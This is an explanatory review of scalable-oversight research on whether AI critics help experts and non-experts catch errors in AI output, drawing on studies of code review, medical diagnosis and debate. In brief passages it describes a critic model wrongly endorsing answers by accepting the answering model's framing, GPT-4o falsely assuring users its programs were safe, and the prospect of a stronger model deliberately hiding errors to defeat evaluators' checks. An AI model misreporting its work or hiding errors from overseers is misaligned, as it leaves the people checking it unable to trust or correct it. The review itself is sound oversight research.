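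A calculation with made-up numbers shows how misleading that can be. Suppose that 90% of the individual claims in arguments for right answers are true, and 80% of those in arguments for wrong answers. Someone who is 75% confident that an answer is right checks one claim in the argument for it. If the claim is true, their confidence should rise only to 77%. If it is false, their confidence should fall to 60%. A confirmed claim is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion, and one error matters much more. A person who feels reassured by each confirmed claim will end up far too confident in an argument with only one bad step.

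A critique could help by pointing the evaluator directly to the bad step. GPT-4's suggested research questions did this poorly, and experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to put a non-expert on a useful track. Among the first 67 freelancers, those given the questions did slightly worse (72%) than those without them (74%). The difference disappeared among the next 39, who had revised instructions and could earn the bonus.

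The ten people who worked without any AI were as accurate on average as the groups that saw GPT-4's answer. The best two got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 people who saw the answer. This shows that careful researchers could do much better than the average participant in either group, but with only ten people, it isn't strong evidence that seeing the AI's answer made the others less accurate.

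Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the original success may come from a simple strategy in which people give their own answer if they know it and otherwise accept the AI's. This works as long as people know some answers that the AI gets wrong, but it requires no ability to judge the AI's arguments and becomes less useful as the AI gets more questions right.

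### Ground-truth tests in 2026

The most favourable recent result comes from law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI aid for reviewing default judgments, which are court rulings against a party who did not respond to a lawsuit. Unaided people did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked, but people with its help did better than the AI on most of them. Aided people caught most of the AI's mistakes. They followed some of its wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided people had judged correctly, but the gains from correct advice outweighed these losses. Splitting the verdict into separate requirements may have made the AI's advice easier to check, though other differences from the earlier experiments could also explain the better result.

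*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Help called "Top-2", which apparently showed the AI's two leading answers, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Seeing the AI's output directly, in contrast, led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. Offering two candidate answers may therefore reduce over-reliance with less reading than two full arguments require.

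People can also recognise bad advice without changing their verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI's was wrong and 17% when it was right. Revising so rarely protects experts from over-relying on the AI, but it also means they gain little from good advice.

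The form of support affects trust as well as accuracy. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI answers, 70% of which were correct, along with one of three kinds of supporting information. People trusted the AI more and accepted its answers more often when the support came from a language model than when it was a PDF or a selection of source passages. The study found no evidence that this lowered their overall accuracy.

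### What stronger critics could fix

Better critics should fix some of these failures. The 2024 critic did not find the bugs in the competition programs, so it gave evaluators little useful information. Recent agents find many bugs that human reviewers missed, so repeating the experiment with one of them might well produce a different result. In the 2022 comparison, human-written critiques improved accuracy, which suggests that a model could do the same if its critiques were at least as good. Current models could probably also write better research questions than GPT-4 did.

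Over-reliance would remain. Jain and colleagues' raters followed wrong judgements despite warnings and financial incentives, and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers after doing their own research. A more accurate AI would give people fewer wrong answers to follow, but their attempts to correct it would more often be mistaken. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people reacted to its reports as Jain and colleagues' raters did, they would reach 84% accuracy, 11 points below the AI, mostly because they would reject correct judgements. To improve on the AI, people would need to see mainly the cases where it is likely to be wrong, or become much better at recognising those cases.

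A second AI may not avoid the problem either. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), models took the roles of critic and judge. In 85–100% of the cases where a critic wrongly endorsed an answer, it had accepted the answering model's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that framing rather than the original question. A human evaluator who then read the critic's endorsement would have two AI opinions in favour of the wrong answer and no independent check.

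Some ways of catching errors may stop working as models improve. Many of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment noticed that the chatbot had contradicted itself. This would not work with a stronger model that is wrong but consistent, or one that deliberately hides an error.

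## Raising non-experts or amplifying experts

Comparing the accuracy of non-experts and experts, each with and without a critic, shows whether the critic replaces scarce expertise or mainly makes capable people more thorough. A critic lifts non-experts to expert level if non-experts who use it judge at least as accurately as experts who don't. It amplifies experts if it raises their accuracy more than non-experts' accuracy.

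One critic can do both. Here is an invented example, in percentages of correct verdicts:

| | Without critic | With critic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 50 | 72 | 22 |
| Experts | 70 | 95 | 25 |

A company that pays experts for this work could replace them with non-experts who use the critic and lose no accuracy. But it would get much better verdicts by giving the critic to its experts.

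The critic's accuracy on its own also matters. Suppose that rejecting every answer in which the critic reports a serious flaw, and accepting the rest, gives the right verdict 80% of the time. With the critic's help, the experts then score 15 points higher than the critic alone. The non-experts score 8 points lower than the critic alone, even though they do better than unaided experts, because they are wrong more often than right when they overrule it. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment likewise scored lower with a chatbot's help than the chatbot did alone.

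### Who took part in the OpenAI studies

Each OpenAI study used one pool of contractors, so neither could measure all four accuracies. The 2022 task of criticising summaries required little expertise beyond fluent English. Saunders and colleagues warn that such an easy task leaves little room for assistance to help, and that good results on it might not carry over to harder ones. They also consider it unlikely that their model wrote critiques that no contractor would have written, so it added little expertise.

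The 2024 contractors sometimes lacked the specialised knowledge needed to review a program, but McAleese and colleagues report that they declined only 4% of tasks, typically because the task was broken or not in English. They therefore seem to have reviewed many programs they were poorly equipped to judge. Expertise might also vary by task, since a contractor who knows file paths well may know little about encryption libraries. Asking contractors to rate their familiarity with each task would have been an easy way to compare skill levels within the pool.

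The 2022 task used only one pool of evaluators, so the results are consistent with the critic either raising non-experts or amplifying experts. A professional editor doing the same task might have gained nothing from the critic, or twice as much as the contractors did.

### Non-experts who can test a claim

The case for using critics to help non-experts rests on flaws that are hard to think of but easy to confirm, like the one in the "/safedir" function. Saunders and colleagues mention that some evaluators may not recognise a slur in an answer. If a critic points it out, they can look it up in a dictionary. In both cases the critic supplies knowledge that the evaluator lacked but can check.

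Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a way to test whether non-experts can get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do. The design, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of typical people and experts. The non-experts may not use help from experts, including anything experts have already written. Experts judge the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice out of GPT-3 without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

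Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Ten people each answered 100 questions, with five people on each of two tasks. One task used exam questions on specialised subjects. The other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and had a five-minute limit. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

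These results exclude one participant from each group. Without help, the two had scored 84% and 89%, compared with 57% and 49% for the others, and had also beaten the model. Excluding them made sense because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide. But they were the closest to experts in the experiment, and their gains would have given a first hint about amplification, though from only one person per task.

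People who struggled with the exam questions mostly lacked knowledge, whereas those answering questions about the stories mainly lacked time to read. Success with the stories is therefore closer to making capable people more thorough than to supplying knowledge they lack. The aid was a chat assistant, not a critic, and Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis raises doubts about how much people checked its answers.

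*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback that points out faults. People described a task for a robot arm in ordinary English, and GPT-4o wrote the program. Five critics then checked the simulated movement for problems such as collisions and excessive speed. The critics were ordinary programs, not language models, and applied fixed rules, such as giving a warning above one speed and an error above a higher one. The user could press a button to send a critic's message to GPT-4o, which revised the program.

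The 18 participants came from a university mailing list and were between 19 and 68 years old. The paper reports no screening for skill in programming or robotics, and there was no expert group. Half of the participants had the critics. The table gives average program quality on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Task | With critics | Without critics | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 0.026 |
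| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.221 |

The differences on the first two tasks are large for such a small study, though neither would be significant after a standard correction for running three tests. The scoring is a bigger problem, because the quality score came from the same five critics. People who had the critics could see what would lower their score and press a button to fix it. The score also didn't measure whether the robot completed its task, and some automatic fixes followed the safety rules so strictly that they interfered with the task.

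One participant admitted to "just being kind of lazy" and relying on the buttons without analysing the feedback. This reliance can work if the rules are sound, but then the expertise comes from whoever wrote the rules. Kim and colleagues based their rules on an existing model of robotics expertise, but acknowledge that they did not check the critics' output against experts' judgements.

In another comparison, without participants, GPT-4o received the rules as text and checked its own programs. It often described a program as safe when the simulated movement broke the rules. Average quality was 6.3, compared with 7.7 when separate critics checked the movement, although the programs checked by critics also went through more rounds of revision. A non-expert reading GPT-4o's assurances would have had no reason to doubt them, so a test they can run is more useful to them than a well-written explanation.

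### What experts can do with a critique

Experts have two obvious advantages when they use a critic: they notice more of the flaws it leaves out, and they are better at telling its true claims from its false ones. A simple calculation shows that these advantages affect the gain from a critic in opposite ways. Suppose an evaluator working alone finds a share u of the flaws, the critic independently finds a share c, and the evaluator accepts a share a of the critic's true comments. Then:

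flaws found with the critic = u + (1 − u) × c × a

Here are three invented cases, all with a critic that finds 60% of the flaws:

| | Found alone (u) | True comments accepted (a) | Found with critic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% | 95% | 78.5% | 28.5 points |
| Non-experts who can check the comments | 20% | 95% | 65.6% | 45.6 points |
| Non-experts who often can't | 20% | 50% | 44.0% | 24.0 points |

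Experts end up ahead in every case, partly because they find more of what the critic missed. But because experts also find more without the critic, it has less to add, which reduces their gain. In this example, experts gain more than non-experts only if non-experts accept fewer than about 59% of the true comments. Both tests therefore depend on how well non-experts can check a critique.

A stronger critic could bring non-experts to expert level even if they judge its comments poorly. If non-experts accept only half of its true comments, they reach the unaided experts' 50% once the critic finds 75% of the flaws. That rate is plausible given the best agent's results in Yang and colleagues' test. Experts would still gain more, so both tests would be positive.

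The formula leaves out false comments, which give experts a clearer advantage. As in the earlier example with 1,000 answers, a critic could help experts who reject most of its false flags but reduce the accuracy of less careful non-experts.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales workers with no professional experience in programming or data science to find flaws in an AI's analyses of marketing data. They warned participants repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes, and paid the best three a bonus. No flaw was obvious enough for everyone to catch, and every participant missed some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions.

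Despite their lack of training, the participants raised some valid technical objections, but they also raised invalid ones. One wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it, which reverses the usual practice. They were also better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions. Most failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored seasonal effects, even though they had the marketing knowledge needed to see it.

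Virk and Liu then tried to make the AI's output easier to evaluate. Eighteen new participants saw each analysis broken into steps, and for half of the analyses they also saw two alternatives to each of the AI's choices. The alternatives resemble critiques because they point to something the AI could have done better, but in many cases they had little effect, even when they pointed directly to a flaw.

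In one example from the paper, the AI measured its sales forecasts by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, which came to about 133,936,095. Most people can't tell from that number whether the forecasts are any good. One suggested alternative was R-squared, which runs from 0% to 100% and shows more intuitively how well a model fits the data. A data scientist would recognise the problem at once, and could also take the square root of the original figure to get a typical error of about 11,600 in the units used for sales. Someone who knows neither measure has little basis for choosing between them.

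The alternatives may even have distracted people from a simpler flaw in another task, where the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. On four of the eight tasks, however, people with alternatives found the most flaws, mostly ones that the alternatives didn't mention. The groups were small. Also, a critique that states a flaw should be easier to use than a list of options.

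Several studies suggest that experienced people are harder to impress. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), programmers rated a language model's explanations of faults in code, which resemble critiques. Those with one year of experience gave higher ratings on all five criteria than those with three years. The more experienced group distinguished more between explanations, especially on conciseness and relevance. The same explanation may be more useful to someone who knows less, so the higher ratings don't prove that the beginners were too trusting.

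*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking tests with an AI assistant, gives more direct evidence. Experts mainly used the assistant to double-check their answers and were more likely to recognise and ignore its false claims, which non-experts often failed to do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed a similar pattern among 20 professionals. Experts more often reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied its output or reviewed it superficially.

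Greater scepticism does not guarantee a greater benefit, though. GPT-4's reviews didn't help the experienced developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* find a greater number of serious flaws, and, as in the encryption example, even a skilled programmer may be unable to check a comment about an unfamiliar library.

### Experiments that compare skill levels

No experiment with written critiques appears to have measured all four accuracies. The table shows whom the main studies tested:

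| Study | Participants | Aid | Skill levels compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Contractors fluent in English | Critiques of summaries | None |
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with a median of five years of Python | Critiques of code | None |
| *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* | 29 professional developers | AI-written code reviews | None |
| Bowman and colleagues | Ten people from a data-labelling company | Chat assistant | None |
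| Kim and colleagues | 18 people from a university mailing list | Rule-based warnings | None |
| Virk and Liu | 28 marketing and sales professionals | Separate steps and alternatives | None |
| *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* | Programmers | Explanations of faults | One and three years of experience, but only their ratings |

Many medical studies have compared how much AI helps experts and non-experts, though most tested aids that suggest a diagnosis or treatment instead of criticising one. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found nine studies in which AI improved both groups' performance to a similar degree, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts gained more. This is some evidence that AI does not usually help experts more than non-experts, but the count gives small and large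 studies equal weight, and the studies defined "expert" differently.

Three individual studies show what such results look like. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* gave 42 orthopaedic physicians suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested language-model support for decisions about stroke patients. *AI-augmented differential diagnosis of granulomatous rosacea and lupus miliaris disseminatus faciei* tested a computer model trained to distinguish two skin diseases. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions before and after the physicians had help:

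| Task | Less expert group | More expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Rare orthopaedic diseases | 42.2 → 68.8 (27 intermediate physicians) | 58.7 → 83.3 (15 senior physicians) |
| Stroke treatment | 60.0 → 84.6 (non-specialists) | 66.7 → 83.3 (junior specialists) |
| Skin diseases | 58.3 → 68.3 (two general practitioners) | 68.9 → 72.2 (three dermatologists) |

The less expert group with AI clearly beat the more expert group without it on the first two tasks and came within a point on the third. In the stroke study, the comparison in the table is with junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly with AI, which the researchers attribute to their already high scores. The skin study was so small that one decision by a general practitioner accounted for 1.7 percentage points.

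The orthopaedic results also show that which group gained more can depend on how the gain is measured. Intermediate physicians gained 26.6 percentage points and senior physicians 24.7. But senior physicians' errors fell by 60%, compared with 46% for intermediate physicians, and their odds of a correct diagnosis rose by a factor of 3.5, compared with 3.0. The difference between the groups' gains was not statistically significant in the study's own analysis. Every physician also saw the same 40 cases twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

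In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed blood diseases. The less experienced groups did significantly worse at first, but the differences were no longer significant after everyone had seen the model's output. With seven physicians per level and only five cases, the study could easily have missed a remaining difference.

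Results like these are encouraging for patients, but they are weak evidence that non-experts can check an AI's work, because copying the AI also narrows the gap between non-experts and experts. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, non-experts 50% and experts 70%. If everyone copies the AI on a random 60% of cases, non-experts reach 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68% and experts reach 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, even though nobody checked the AI's work. To distinguish copying from checking, a study has to report how each group does when the AI is wrong.

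Critiques are harder to copy than diagnoses because the evaluator still has to turn a list of flaws into a verdict, so the medical studies may overstate how much a critic would help non-experts. Experts may follow bad advice too. Of the 11 medical studies that looked at how expertise affects clinicians' decisions, four found that experts followed the AI less often than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship.

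*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with experts and with models working alone. The aided novices beat the experts on several benchmarks, but the best model alone beat the aided novices on most benchmarks with available data. On one, aided novices scored 0.253, about half the models' own score of 0.492, while unaided experts scored 0.325. But on a benchmark of very difficult questions, aided novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Non-experts can therefore add something to a model's work, but that depends heavily on the task.

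The missing experiment, which would compare how much critiques help experts and non-experts, would have to be large. Detecting that experts gain 5 points more than non-experts takes about 32 times as many verdicts per group as detecting a 20-point gain in one group, assuming all verdicts are independent and equally variable. The difference is a quarter of the size, which multiplies the number of verdicts by 16, and comparing two gains doubles the variance, which doubles the number again. Testing only whether aided non-experts come close to unaided experts would take far fewer verdicts.

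### Where experts would still be needed

Even if critics bring non-experts to expert level, building and testing the critics can still require expertise. For example, planting a subtle bug in an encryption program requires knowing how encryption can fail, and rating critiques of that program requires much the same knowledge. At OpenAI, more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the contractors' ratings, covering a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks.

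Evaluating critics in a new field can take many specialists. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists judged whether individual criticisms of research papers were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The study argues that overall scores can hide differences between AI reviewers, since one may exaggerate minor concerns while another misses flaws in a paper's methods that any specialist would catch.

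Companies can train people instead of hiring specialists, but that is also expensive. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), where people work with AI to describe videos, new annotators typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. Training cost more than the annotation itself and was the main reason the researchers limited their first release to about 4,000 videos. They also paid experienced annotators to check the others' work, and paid them more when there were more mistakes to fix.

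Experts would not have to judge every answer. To estimate non-experts' accuracy to within 5 points when it is around 80%, experts need to judge about 250 randomly chosen answers, whether the non-experts have judged ten thousand or a million. Helping non-experts judge more accurately is therefore valuable even if it never removes the need for experts. But if only one answer in 100 has a dangerous flaw, a sample of 250 would contain two or three of them, too few to show how often non-experts miss such flaws. Experts would also have to judge a new sample when the critic or the type of answer changed.

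Experts' mistakes limit what these checks can show. If experts and non-experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on only 82% of answers. A company that treated the experts as infallible would therefore underestimate the non-experts' accuracy. McAleese and colleagues hope that other researchers will release difficult datasets with reliable expert labels, which would make such comparisons more accurate.

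Critics could also affect how many people become experts. Ma and colleagues found that people who worked with AI in ways that preserved their understanding tended to get less of the task done. If employers favour speed, non-experts may learn less from checking AI output than earlier reviewers learned from finding flaws themselves. Nobody appears to have followed users of critics for long enough to know whether this happens.

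In 2024, McAleese and colleagues expected models to soon produce work that even seasoned experts could not reliably assess. Where hidden tests or formal proofs can show whether an answer is right, experts would no longer have to act as the reference. Elsewhere, the best available reference might be an expert working with a critic, and comparing against that reference would not reveal mistakes they both make.
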